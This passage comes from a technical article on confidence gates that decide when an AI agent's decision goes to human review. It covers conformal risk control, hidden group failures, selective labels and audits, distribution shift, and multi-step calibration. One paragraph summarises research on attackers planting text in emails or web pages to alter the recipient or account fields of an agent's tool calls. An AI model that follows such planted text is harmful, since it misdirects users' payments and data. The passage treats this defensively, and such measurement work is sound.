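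*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this average runs over the labelled cases as well as the next case. A shop that happens to draw an easy sample will set too lenient a threshold, and the guarantee allows this as long as other possible samples make up for it. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with a 10 percent limit on the share of each polyp that the software missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean share missed was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many single splits must have exceeded the limit. A shop that sets its threshold once has only one sample, so a guarantee like Geifman and El-Yaniv's is usually more useful to it.

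Readers can also easily mistake what the limit is a share of. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) apply conformal risk control to a phone agent, where a wrong tap can send money that the user can't get back. Their loss counts the harmful actions the agent carried out as a share of all the actions it proposed, but they write that a limit of 1 percent keeps harmful actions to 1 percent of autonomous actions on average. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions and the gate accepts 200, the limit allows ten harmful ones, which is 5 percent of the accepted actions.

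The original method can't limit selective risk directly, because selective risk sometimes falls when the gate becomes more lenient. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss behaves this way, the true risk can exceed the limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) offers a correction that depends on how far the threshold moves when the developer leaves out one labelled case. In a test with 1,000 labelled ImageNet photographs and a target accuracy of 90 percent, accuracy was just below the target with the uncorrected threshold and slightly above it with the corrected one. Learn then Test, a method that gives a high-probability guarantee, deferred many more cases. The correction was only 0.6 percentage points, but developers have to estimate it by resampling, and Angelopoulos has left proving that this estimate is reliable for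 future work.

According to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), a newer method for language models called COIN limits the error rate of accepted answers with high probability, while another called LEC limits an expected value and defers fewer cases.

### When a low average hides a bad group

A gate can meet any of these limits while its errors are concentrated in one small group. Suppose it accepts 1,000 requests and the model gets ten wrong, for a selective risk of 1 percent. If 50 of the requests concern missing parcels and five of the errors are among them, the error rate in that group is 10 percent. In general, a limit of α on the error rate across all accepted cases allows an error rate of up to α/s in a group that makes up a share s of them.

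*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to the fields in an AI agent's tool calls, the structured requests it sends to other software. It studies attackers who plant text in emails or web pages to change those fields. Destination fields, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12 percent of the total, so a 1 percent limit over all fields could allow attackers to change about 8 percent of destination fields. In one test with a 10 percent overall limit, the gate let through only 2.9 percent, but this included every recipient or account field under attack.

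Deferring more cases may not help the weakest group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained standard classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading cue often accompanies the right label. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so an X-ray classifier may learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in untreated patients. The researchers grouped cases by each combination of label and cue, then measured each group's accuracy on accepted cases as they raised the confidence threshold.

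Average accuracy improved on all five datasets as the classifier abstained more. On MultiNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, lowering coverage from 100 to 50 percent raised accuracy from 77 to 95 percent in the second-worst group but only from 65 to 75 percent in the worst, so the gap grew from 12 to 20 points. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier abstained more, because its most confident answers there were more often wrong. Results on the other three datasets were mixed.

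Jones and colleagues also compared each gate with an imaginary one that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. The real gates did worse than the imaginary ones for the weakest group. When the researchers trained models to have similar accuracy across groups, abstaining helped every group, but this method requires group labels during training. They chose datasets with known misleading cues, so their results give little evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

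An operator who knows the groups can set a threshold for each. Salem and colleagues arrange groups in a tree, with small groups inside larger ones, and divide the allowed chance of failure among them so that all the limits hold at once. A question's confidence is first compared with the threshold for its smallest group. If it is too low, it is compared with the threshold for the larger group, which is set using only questions that the smaller groups did not accept. The table compares this method with a single threshold on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, with a 10 percent limit on the error rate.

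| Model | Coverage, single threshold | Coverage, group thresholds | Selective risk, single threshold | Selective risk, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

For Qwen, reviews rose from 151 to 522 per 1,000 questions. In return, the error rate stayed within the limit in all 500 trials for Qwen and Llama, and in 97 percent of trials for Gemma. But the model's own confidence determined which questions were grouped as easy, medium or hard. Separate thresholds for different ranges of the same score add no new information, so a stricter single threshold might have achieved much the same.

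A second experiment gives better evidence for group thresholds. Salem and colleagues raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half, and the single threshold broke the limit in up to 47 percent of trials. When they used another model's confidence to identify the hard questions, the single threshold broke the limit in 31 to 39 percent of trials, compared with 2 to 7 percent for separate group thresholds without the tree. Group thresholds alone therefore fixed most of the problem. The tree adds a guarantee for all groups together and a fallback for groups with few cases.

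Small groups still need enough labels of their own. Certifying a 1 percent limit on the error rate would take about 300 cases, but Rahman and colleagues had only about 91 fields containing passwords or similar credentials, enough to support a limit of about 3 percent. If a shop handles ten types of request and wants to show an error rate below 1 percent in all ten at once, with 95 percent confidence, it needs 528 error-free cases of each type, or 5,280 in total.

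### Counting losses instead of errors

Two gates with the same selective risk can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose gates E and F each accept 800 of 1,000 requests, and eight of the accepted requests are wrong. Their selective risk is 1 percent. All eight of E's errors are mistaken store credits that cost $20 each to put right. F makes six of those errors and also pays two $900 laptop refunds into a stranger's bank account, where the shop can't recover them. The shop can compare the gates by their severity-weighted risk:

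severity-weighted risk = (total loss from accepted errors) / (accepted cases)

For E this is $160/800, or $0.20 per accepted request. For F it is $1,920/800, or $2.40, twelve times as much.

Rare, large losses make this average loss hard to measure. If one accepted request in 1,000 leads to an irreversible $900 error, a test with 800 accepted requests has a 45 percent chance of containing none. E made no such errors in its test, but its true rate could still be as high as 0.37 percent. That rate would add $3.37 per request, which is more than F's entire measured loss. The shop should report the average loss and, separately, the rate of irreversible errors with its upper bound.

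Conformal risk control can limit the average loss directly if the shop knows the largest possible loss from a single request. The method adds that maximum to the total loss from accepted errors in the labelled requests, then divides by the number of labelled requests plus one. The result must not exceed the limit. With a maximum of $900 and a limit of $0.20 per request, averaged over all requests including deferred ones, the shop needs at least 4,499 labelled requests even if none of them led to a loss.

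When nobody knows the loss in dollars, people or models can rank the consequences. For their benchmark, Lei and colleagues showed language models four questions at a time, had them pick the ones where a failure would do the most and the least harm, and converted these choices into a severity weight for each question. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0 percent of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 61.7 percent, but Gemini had the better severity-weighted score, 0.823 against 0.730. GPT-5.6 Sol answered more often, which helped in subjects where errors do little harm and hurt where they do more. Severity does not explain the whole difference, because half of the benchmark's questions should be refused, and Gemini refused 92 percent of those while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62 percent.

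A developer might also try to reduce costly errors by giving costly examples more weight in training. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) tested this at different coverages. The weighting lowered the cost-weighted error on a synthetic dataset but raised it at every coverage on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The shop should therefore check the weighted risk of the finished gate even if the developer accounted for costs in training.

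### The errors that nobody records

All these measures require knowing the right outcome for accepted cases, which a gate in live use usually doesn't provide. When the gate defers a request, an employee decides it, and the shop can see whether the agent was wrong. But normally nobody checks the requests the gate accepts. Customers may complain about a refusal, but few will report a refund they should not have received.

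Researchers call it the selective labels problem when outcomes are known only for cases selected by an earlier decision. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of pretrial release, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases them. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), a child-maltreatment hotline learns the outcome only for calls that staff decide to follow up. Medicine has a similar problem when only some patients get a definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites Corbin and colleagues (2023), who found that evaluating a model only on patients with known outcomes can seriously bias estimates of its performance.

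The shop's records would be misleading in the same way. With score B from the section on calibration and a threshold of 0.5, staff would find the agent right on only 52 percent of the 200 deferred requests, although it is right on 90 percent of all requests. If the shop also assumed the agent was right on every accepted request that drew no complaint, it could miss all four errors among the accepted requests.

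Statistical corrections can estimate missing outcomes from similar cases, but only if every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that this is rarely reasonable to assume, because people may always make the same decision on easy cases and so never see the outcome of the other decision. At a handoff gate, no request above the threshold goes to a person, so the assumption fails completely. For an exact estimate, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also assumes that, among cases with the same recorded information, which ones get a label is random.

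A random audit meets both conditions. The shop randomly selects a share of accepted requests, and an employee decides each one as if the gate had deferred it. If the gate accepts 800 requests a week and the shop audits 5 percent, staff check 40 a week. At $5 per review, 299 audits take seven and a half weeks and cost $1,495, while 3,000 take almost a year and a half and cost $15,000.

Checking the results every week and stopping when they look good would invalidate the simple bound, just as trying several thresholds does. A confidence sequence is an interval that is updated as results arrive and stays valid however often the auditor looks at it. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) used one to estimate how many of 30,908 image labels were wrong. The true share was 8.09 percent, and a median of 1,394 labels had to be checked to get within two percentage points of it. A simple random sample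 with its size fixed in advance would have needed roughly 750.

The shop can audit costly requests more often, as long as it corrects for the different rates. Suppose it accepts 7,000 refunds on phone covers and audits 5 percent of them, and accepts 1,000 on laptops and audits half. Staff find one error among the 350 audited covers and six among the 500 audited laptops. Each cover error represents 20 and each laptop error represents two, so the estimate is 20 + 12 = 32 errors in 8,000 refunds, or 0.4 percent. Dividing the seven errors found by the 850 audits would double the estimate to 0.8 percent. The estimated loss, before any savings from the audit, is $400 on covers and $10,800 on laptops. If staff audit before the money goes out, they also stop the six wrong laptop refunds they find, which saves $5,400, more than the cost of all 850 reviews.

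## Does a score that passed on familiar cases still work when conditions change?

An unchanged gate that met its error limit on last year's requests can exceed that limit this year. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a score was tested on and the cases it is used on. It can worsen the score's calibration, its ranking of right answers above wrong ones, and the error rate at the existing threshold. Each needs its own check, because one can get worse while the others hold steady or improve.

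After relabelling, score B from the section on calibration gives 0.995 to 800 of 1,000 requests and 0.52 to the other 200. Both values match the observed success rates. The shop accepts the 800. The table shows each measure in three later situations if the shop keeps the same score and threshold.

| Situation | Deferred | Accepted errors | Selective risk | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 200 | 4 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.92 |
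| Accepted requests get harder | 200 | 40 | 5.0% | 0.036 | 0.79 |
| Deferred requests get harder | 200 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.044 | 0.95 |
| More requests are doubtful | 400 | 3 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.86 |

When the accepted requests get harder, their success rate falls from 99.5 to 95 percent and accepted errors rise from 4 to 40. Staff can't see this from their reviews, because they still receive 200 requests and still find the agent right on 52 percent of them. When the deferred requests get harder, the agent's success rate on them falls from 52 to 30 percent. The ECE is then higher than when the accepted requests get harder, but the gate lets through no extra errors. In the last row, 200 requests have moved from the confident group to the doubtful one. The score is working as it should, but staff have twice as many requests to review.

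A random audit of accepted requests would reveal the harmful case fairly soon. If staff check 40 accepted requests a week, they have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one error in the first week after the change, compared with 18 percent in a week before it.

### What can change

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right decision for any given input does not. Customers might start sending darker photos, or a larger share of requests might concern missing parcels. The right decision can also change while the inputs stay the same, which is often called concept shift. If the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, refunding a 45-day-old purchase becomes an error.

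Sometimes the right answer isn't among the system's options, as when a classifier of handwritten digits receives a letter. Any answer the gate accepts in such a case is wrong. The agent can also change, through a new tool or a new model version, and the old threshold may no longer suit its scores.

Comparing new inputs with old ones detects only some of these changes. Statistical tests can show that two sets of inputs differ, but Fisch and colleagues point out that such a difference is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy. The shorter return period, for example, makes many decisions wrong without changing the inputs.

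### Calibration under growing corruption

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is an early large study of this problem. The researchers trained classifiers on ordinary data, then tested them on increasingly altered versions of it. For photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities each. They compared several ways of estimating confidence, including temperature scaling fitted on undistorted images and an ensemble of ten separately trained networks.

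Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the distortion increased. With temperature scaling, expected calibration error (ECE) was low under mild distortion but rose significantly under stronger distortion, which makes sense because the method applies the same temperature to clear and blurred photos. Ensembles had the lowest ECE under strong distortion, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help under medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone.

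Recalibrating on old cases can be worse than not recalibrating. Ovadia and colleagues also trained a model to predict clicks on online advertisements, using a dataset of 37 million examples, and then replaced some of the categories describing each advertisement with random ones. On the altered data, the model recalibrated with temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than the original model.

A method's results on familiar cases also didn't show how it would do on altered ones. Stochastic variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each of a network's weights. On handwritten digits, it had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images but by far the best Brier score on strongly rotated or displaced ones. But the researchers struggled to make it work on larger problems, where ensembles usually did best. Most methods also gave high confidence when shown letters instead of digits.

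These results are mainly about calibration, but the study also plotted accuracy above each confidence threshold, which is closer to what a gate does. In those plots, ensembles and dropout (averaging over runs with random parts of the network switched off) were more accurate at high confidence.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions together

Unfamiliar cases usually reach a gate mixed in with familiar ones. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) studied this with BERT, a language model of the time, trained to answer questions by picking out a phrase from a passage. The training questions came from SQuAD, a set based on Wikipedia. Each test combined 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other sets, such as questions about news articles. The model got about 81 percent of the SQuAD questions right, but only 18 to 48 percent of those from the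 other sets.

The model's highest probability was lower on unfamiliar questions, as it should be, but not low enough. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80 percent of the time on familiar questions and 45 percent on unfamiliar ones. If the shop's agent behaved like this, accepting a request at 0.6 would have an expected cost of $4 if the request was familiar and $11 if it was unfamiliar, compared with $5 for a review.

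Mixing familiar and unfamiliar questions also damages the ranking. A familiar question with a confidence of 0.55 may be much more likely to be answered correctly than an unfamiliar one at 0.65, but a gate accepts the unfamiliar one first. This can happen even if confidence ranks the questions well within each group. Kamath and colleagues varied the proportions and found that the highest probability worked well as a confidence score when the questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar, but badly when the two were mixed.

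To address this, they trained a small second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether the answer is right. It uses the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. Its training data included 1,600 unfamiliar questions from a different set than the one in the test, because a developer can't know in advance what users will ask. The table shows the share of questions each approach could answer at a given accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairings of sets.

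| Approach | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Same, with unfamiliar questions added to the model's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on familiar questions only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on both kinds | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the original model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator closes less than a third of the gap to a perfect ranking at 80 percent accuracy, and less than a fifth at 90 percent. Passage length was one of its most useful inputs, partly because length differs between datasets and so helps the calibrator tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. When the researchers could train on examples from the same dataset they would test on, retraining the question-answering model worked better than training a calibrator.

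Some of the apparent overconfidence arose because the answer key marked acceptable answers wrong. For one pair of sets, the researchers read 100 answers to which the calibrator gave high confidence but which the key marked wrong. They judged that 62 should have counted as right because they were valid alternatives or differed only slightly in phrasing. For another pair, the figure was 34. This is another reason to check confident errors by hand before concluding that a score has failed.

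### Is the ranking worse, or only the accuracy?

Two teams disagree about how shift affects a ranking when all the cases change together. Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap between a gate's accuracy and that of a perfect ranking. The gap widened as they corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs more severely, and it was also wider on tissue slides from Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test slides come from a hospital not represented in the training data. They conclude that abstaining no longer isolates the easy cases.

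Cattelan and Silva tuned their repaired confidence score on 5,000 clean ImageNet photographs, then tested it on corrupted photographs and on ImageNetV2, a new set that other researchers collected by repeating the original procedure. On ImageNetV2, the score ranked predictions less well for all 84 classifiers, as measured by normalised AURC. But less accurate classifiers also tend to have a worse normalised AURC on clean photographs, and the same strong relation to accuracy held on the shifted test sets. Cattelan and Silva therefore attribute the decline to the drop in accuracy, not to a separate weakness in the confidence score.

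The choice of measure accounts for part of the disagreement. The gap that Rabanser and Papernot use, averaged over all coverages, is the excess AURC, which also depends on accuracy. For a random ranking by a model with accuracy a, it is

−a × ln(a)

One of Cattelan and Silva's networks, ResNet-50, classified 80.8 percent of the clean photographs correctly, but only 58.9 percent at the second of five levels of corruption. By this formula, the gap for a random ranking grows from 0.172 to 0.312. Even if the network's normalised AURC had stayed the same, the network's gap would have grown by 81 percent. A larger gap alone therefore doesn't show that confidence has become worse at picking out errors.

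However, normalised AURC also got worse, so the choice of measure cannot fully explain the difference. The type of corruption probably doesn't explain it either, because both teams used corruptions from the same family. The real-world shifts are harder to compare. ImageNetV2 imitates the way the original photographs were collected, while a new hospital may prepare and scan its slides differently. The ImageNet models also choose among 1,000 classes, while the Camelyon17 models choose between two. Computing normalised AURC for the same networks at the old hospitals and the new one would show whether the ranking worsened more than expected from the fall in accuracy.

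For an operator, the cause matters less than whether changing the threshold can restore accuracy. At the second level of corruption, ResNet-50 could regain its original accuracy by answering only 52.3 percent of the photographs, or 58.6 percent with the repaired score. A perfect ranking would have let it answer 72.9 percent. But to get these results, someone has to choose a new threshold using corrupted photographs with known labels. The figures don't show how many errors the old threshold would have let through.

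### A language model with less to look at

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) did keep the threshold fixed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now several generations old, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and stated its confidence, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with only six. The table uses a threshold of 0.71 in both conditions. The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy over all answers, calculated from the published averages.

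| | 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without a gate | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Coverage | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Accepted errors per 1,000 questions | 60 | 50 |
| Signed gap | +0.07 | +0.08 |

The gate still worked when the model was given fewer frames. The model made more errors, but the gate deferred more questions and the error rate among accepted answers hardly changed. An operator would also have noticed the change, because reviews rose from 363 to 463 per 1,000 questions.

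Ortiz is more pessimistic and concludes that the model's confidence does not show when it is likely to be wrong. The evidence is that mean confidence fell by only 3.3 percent, from 0.832 to 0.804, when the model lost two-thirds of the frames. But confidence should follow the chance of being right, not the number of frames, and accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. Six well-spaced frames are often enough for a viewer to tell what happened.

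A second experiment gives stronger support for the worry. Ortiz asked the model for only the letter of the answer and used the highest token probability as the confidence score. Ortiz also added two conditions in which the model saw frames from only one half of the video.

| Frames shown | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 from the whole video | 82.4% | 0.871 | +0.047 |
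| 6 from the whole video | 81.3% | 0.876 | +0.063 |
| 6 from the first half | 77.3% | 0.861 | +0.088 |
| 6 from the second half | 78.7% | 0.872 | +0.085 |

With half of the video missing, accuracy dropped by four or five points and confidence by one point at most, so overconfidence nearly doubled. When the model went from 18 frames to six, the share of answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 also rose, from 61 to 63 percent, so a gate at 0.9 would have sent fewer questions to people even though the model had less evidence. Two scores from one model can thus react differently to the same change, so the operator has to test the score that the gate uses.

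The samples are small. With 161 accepted answers in the six-frame condition, the true selective risk could be from about 5 to 15 percent, so the close match between 9.4 and 9.3 percent is partly luck. Ortiz also compressed the images heavily, which altered every input but raised the ungated error rate only from 23.6 to 24.2 percent. A monitor that looked for changes in the inputs could have raised an alarm even though the error rate had barely risen.

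Changing the mix of cases can also cause problems, as Salem and colleagues found when they raised the share of hard science questions. Neither experiment changed an agent's tools, users or model version, all of which change routinely in deployment. Results on video frames or science questions are a poor guide to the effects of those changes.

### Testing a gate at a fixed threshold

The most direct test leaves the gate exactly as it is and gives it new cases:

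1. The shop fixes the score, any recalibration and the threshold on old requests, and writes down the highest selective risk it will accept.
2. It collects a separate sample for each kind of change, such as a new product line, poorer photos or a new payment tool.
3. The agent handles every request in the sample without acting on its decisions, and an employee decides each one independently, including those the gate would accept.
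4. The shop reports coverage, selective risk and the signed gap for each sample, along with the number of accepted requests and an upper bound on their error rate.
5. Only then does it search for the best new threshold, to learn whether moving the old one would help.

The shop should keep the samples separate because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel in a pooled signed gap, as they can in ECE. It should also calculate the signed gap for accepted requests alone. In the harmful case from the start of this section, accepted requests have a stated confidence of 0.995 and a success rate of 0.95, so their gap is +0.045.

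A new model version costs the least to test, because the shop can rerun old requests whose right outcomes it already knows. For other changes, a modest sample can reveal a serious failure. Suppose the old selective risk was 0.5 percent and the shop checks 100 accepted requests for each kind of change, at a cost of $500. If it raises an alarm at three or more errors, it has an 88 percent chance of detecting a rise to 5 percent and a 1.4 percent chance of a false alarm. Showing that the risk is still below 1 percent would take the larger samples described in the last section.

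Coverage is easier to check because it needs no outcomes. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, give a simple bound. If a threshold accepts a certain share of n new cases, then with probability 1 − δ its true coverage in those conditions lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of that share. With 1,000 new requests and 95 percent confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points. An operator can also use unlabelled cases to choose a new threshold that gives the coverage it wants, as Zollo and colleagues do.

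Requiring a fixed coverage is risky for a handoff gate. When 400 of 1,000 requests are doubtful, a shop that insists on 80 percent coverage has to accept 200 of them without review. This raises the number of errors let through from three to about 99. Harder work should lead to more reviews, but the shop would prevent them to save staff time.

As with familiar requests, the shop can use the search for a new threshold in the last step to tell whether recalibration could repair the gate or whether it needs another signal. If only some requests are unfamiliar and the shop can recognise them, it can also try a separate threshold for them.

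### Why guarantees need comparable cases

The guarantees in the last section, including conformal risk control, do not protect against these failures. Suppose the shop applies conformal risk control to the 1,000 original requests, where the gate made four accepted errors. The calculation gives (4 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), so the shop can expect accepted errors on at most 0.5 percent of all requests. Once the accepted requests get harder, the rate rises to 4 percent, eight times the limit.

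The calculation is valid if the requests are exchangeable, meaning that each of the 1,001 is equally likely to be the new one. The average over all of them then describes the new request's risk. If new requests are harder, errors are more likely on them than on old ones, and the average understates the risk. Labelling another 10,000 old requests would only give the shop a more precise estimate of the error rate on old requests.

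Corrections exist, but as Fisch and colleagues note, they need some knowledge of the new conditions or an assumption about them. The best-known correction, reweighting, gives each old case a weight:

weight = (share of such cases among new requests) / (share among old requests)

Suppose the gate accepted 900 old requests about damaged parcels, with 9 errors, and 100 about missing parcels, with 10 errors, for a selective risk of 1.9 percent. Then a strike at the delivery company raises the share of missing parcels among accepted requests from 10 to 40 percent. Each old damaged-parcel request gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and each old missing-parcel request gets a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4. The weighted errors total 9 × 0.67 + 10 × 4 = 46, which gives a selective risk of 4.6 percent. The shop gets this estimate without checking any new requests, and can raise the threshold before the losses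 occur.

Weighting makes the result less precise. Because the estimate now depends heavily on 100 old requests, the weighted sample of 1,000 is only about as informative as 500 equally weighted requests. If the shop doesn't know the new mix but is sure that no type of request has become more than four times as common, it can multiply the old risk by four. The resulting limit of 7.6 percent is safe, but the true risk may be much lower.

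Both calculations assume that the error rate within each type has stayed the same. If thieves start to report delivered parcels as missing, the agent's error rate on missing parcels might rise from 10 to 30 percent. The true selective risk would then be 12.6 percent, but reweighting would still give 4.6 percent. The types must also be narrow enough to capture changes in the mix of cases. If the agent fails mainly on missing laptops, and laptops become more common among the missing parcels, its error rate on missing parcels will rise, but weights based only on "missing" and "damaged" will not reflect the increase.

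Reweighting also cannot supply cases that the old records lack. If the shop starts selling furniture, the old share of furniture requests is zero and the weight is undefined. The shop has to send those requests to staff until it has enough outcomes to test the gate on them. Even where reweighting corrects the risk estimate, it does not change how the score ranks requests, so the only threshold that meets the shop's limit may defer nearly everything.

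## If an agent's confidence is calibrated at each step, is it calibrated for the whole task?

The gates described so far each handle one answer at a time. An agent that handles a refund may take twenty steps: it finds the order, reads the return policy, examines the photos and eventually pays the customer. Many agents can give a confidence for each step, and the shop has to work out what those scores imply about the whole refund. Even if every step's score is perfectly calibrated, multiplying the scores can give a badly wrong chance of success, because multiplication ignores whether errors tend to occur in the same tasks. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, criticises existing methods for treating each step of a tool-using agent in isolation.

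Lin and colleagues define two kinds of calibration for agents. Step-level calibration is the familiar kind, applied to single steps:

P(step t is right | confidence in step t = p) = p

Trajectory-level calibration concerns an estimate that the whole task will succeed. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, and the agent or the operator can make such an estimate after any step:

P(task succeeds | estimate after step t = r) = r

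This must hold separately for each t, among the trajectories that reach it, so underconfidence early in a task can't offset overconfidence later. The shop needs this kind of calibration because it loses money on wrong refunds, whatever happened at the individual steps.

### Two steps and one coin

Suppose a task has two steps and succeeds only if both are right. Each step is right half the time, and the agent always gives a confidence of 0.5, so it is calibrated at both steps. Multiplying the two confidences gives 1/4.

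In Lin and colleagues' example, one coin toss decides both steps. If heads makes both steps right and tails makes both wrong, the task succeeds half the time. If heads makes only step 1 right and tails makes only step 2 right, the task never succeeds. The step scores and their product are the same in both cases.

For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact formula is

P(both right) = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

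Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. It is 1 when the coin makes the steps agree, which adds 1/4 to the product, and −1 when it makes them differ, which subtracts 1/4. The product is right only when ρ is 0. For two steps with high success rates, though, it can't be far from the true value. With both at 0.95, the true value must lie between 0.90 and 0.95, and the product is 0.9025.

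With three or more steps, knowing the correlation between every pair isn't enough to work out how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose steps 1 and 2 are each right half the time, independently of each other, and step 3 is right exactly when they are both right or both wrong. Every pair of steps is then uncorrelated, but all three are right 1/4 of the time, rather than the 1/8 expected if all three were independent. If step 3 is instead right exactly when only one of the other two is right, every pair is still uncorrelated, but the task never succeeds.

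### Twenty steps at 0.95

If twenty steps are independent and each is right 95 percent of the time, the chance that all are right is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. A gate that compares the confidence at each step with the shop's threshold of 0.75 would accept all twenty. But the refund would be wrong 64 percent of the time, and the expected loss would be about $12.80, while a review costs $5. Each step would need a success rate of 0.986 for the whole task to reach 0.75.

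If errors at different steps aren't independent, the chance that the whole task succeeds can be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent. If every 20-step task contains exactly one wrong step, at a random position, each step is right 95 percent of the time but no task succeeds. If all the errors fall in the same 5 percent of tasks, 95 percent of tasks succeed. A constant score of 0.95 is calibrated at each step in both cases, but the shop should review every refund in the first case and accept every refund in the second.

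The success rate on real tasks is probably higher than 0.36, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose 80 percent of requests are easy, with each step right 99 percent of the time, and 20 percent are hard, with each step right 79 percent of the time. The average accuracy per step is still 95 percent, but 66 percent of the tasks succeed because the errors are concentrated in the hard ones.

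An early mistake that makes every later step wrong has a similar effect. If the agent picks the wrong order in 10 percent of tasks, and this makes all five steps of the task wrong, each step has a success rate of 0.9. Multiplying the five rates gives 0.59, although 90 percent of the tasks succeed, because it counts the same mistake five times.

A different product is always exact, provided that the task succeeds only when every step is right:

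P(task succeeds) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

Here q_t is the chance that step t is right given that all earlier steps were right. With the mix of easy and hard requests, q₂₀ is 0.989, because a task whose first nineteen steps were right is almost certainly easy. Step 20's success rate across all tasks is 0.95, because it includes tasks that had already failed.

Lin and colleagues derive how far the two rates differ at step k:

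q_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1})

R_{k−1} is the share of tasks with no wrong step before step k, and ρ_k is the correlation between getting step k right and getting every earlier step right. The last factor grows as fewer tasks remain free of errors, so the same correlation has a larger effect later in a task. With a success rate of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.1, the difference is half a percentage point at step 2. It is 2.8 points at step 20 if 38 percent of tasks are still free of errors.

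A more informative step score can avoid the problem. If the agent's confidence were 0.99 at each step of an easy request and 0.79 at each step of a hard one, the products would be 0.82 and 0.01, which are the true chances of success for the two kinds of request. This score and a constant 0.95 are both calibrated at every step, but only the informative score gives the right chance for the whole task when multiplied. Multiplying works here because the steps are independent once the agent knows how hard the request is. An agent that has picked the wrong order without noticing can't account for that mistake in its later scores.

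### What counts as a right step?

All of these calculations need a label for each step, but the correct label is often unclear. One option is to judge a step by whether it met its immediate goal. If the agent was looking for an order from March and found one, the step counts as correct. But the customer may have placed two orders in March, and only a complaint a week later shows that the agent chose the wrong one.

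Lin and colleagues discuss an alternative in which a step counts as right exactly when the task can still succeed after it. When the coin makes the two steps differ, step 1 always counts as wrong, because even if it achieves its immediate goal, step 2 will fail. A confidence of 0.5 in step 1 is then miscalibrated, so this version of the counterexample no longer works.

The alternative rule removes only part of the mismatch between steps and task, although Lin and colleagues conclude that it removes all of it. When the coin makes both steps right or both wrong, each step still counts as right half the time, so the product is still 1/4 while the true chance is 1/2. The label of the last step is now the outcome of the task, so multiplying the steps' confidences counts the same failure more than once. They acknowledge that the rule also has a practical drawback. Nobody can observe during a task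 whether success is still possible, and estimating that is the problem the shop started with.

Retries cause a different problem because the formulas assume that one failed step fails the task. An agent whose search returns nothing can search again and still pay the right refund. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 10 percent chance of failure, and the agent notices every failure and can retry the step once with the same chance of failure. Counting only first attempts gives a success rate of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. With retries, a step fails only if both attempts fail, so the success rate is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90.

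Trajectory-level calibration doesn't depend on any of these choices, because it compares the estimate with the outcome of the whole task. To measure it, the shop only needs to know whether the refund was right.

### Overconfidence and dependence in practice

Two separate errors can affect the product of an agent's step scores. The scores may differ from the true success rates of the steps, and the steps may depend on each other. Lin and colleagues separate the two by adding and subtracting the product of the step success rates:

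product of scores − true success rate = (product of scores − product of step success rates) − (true success rate − product of step success rates)

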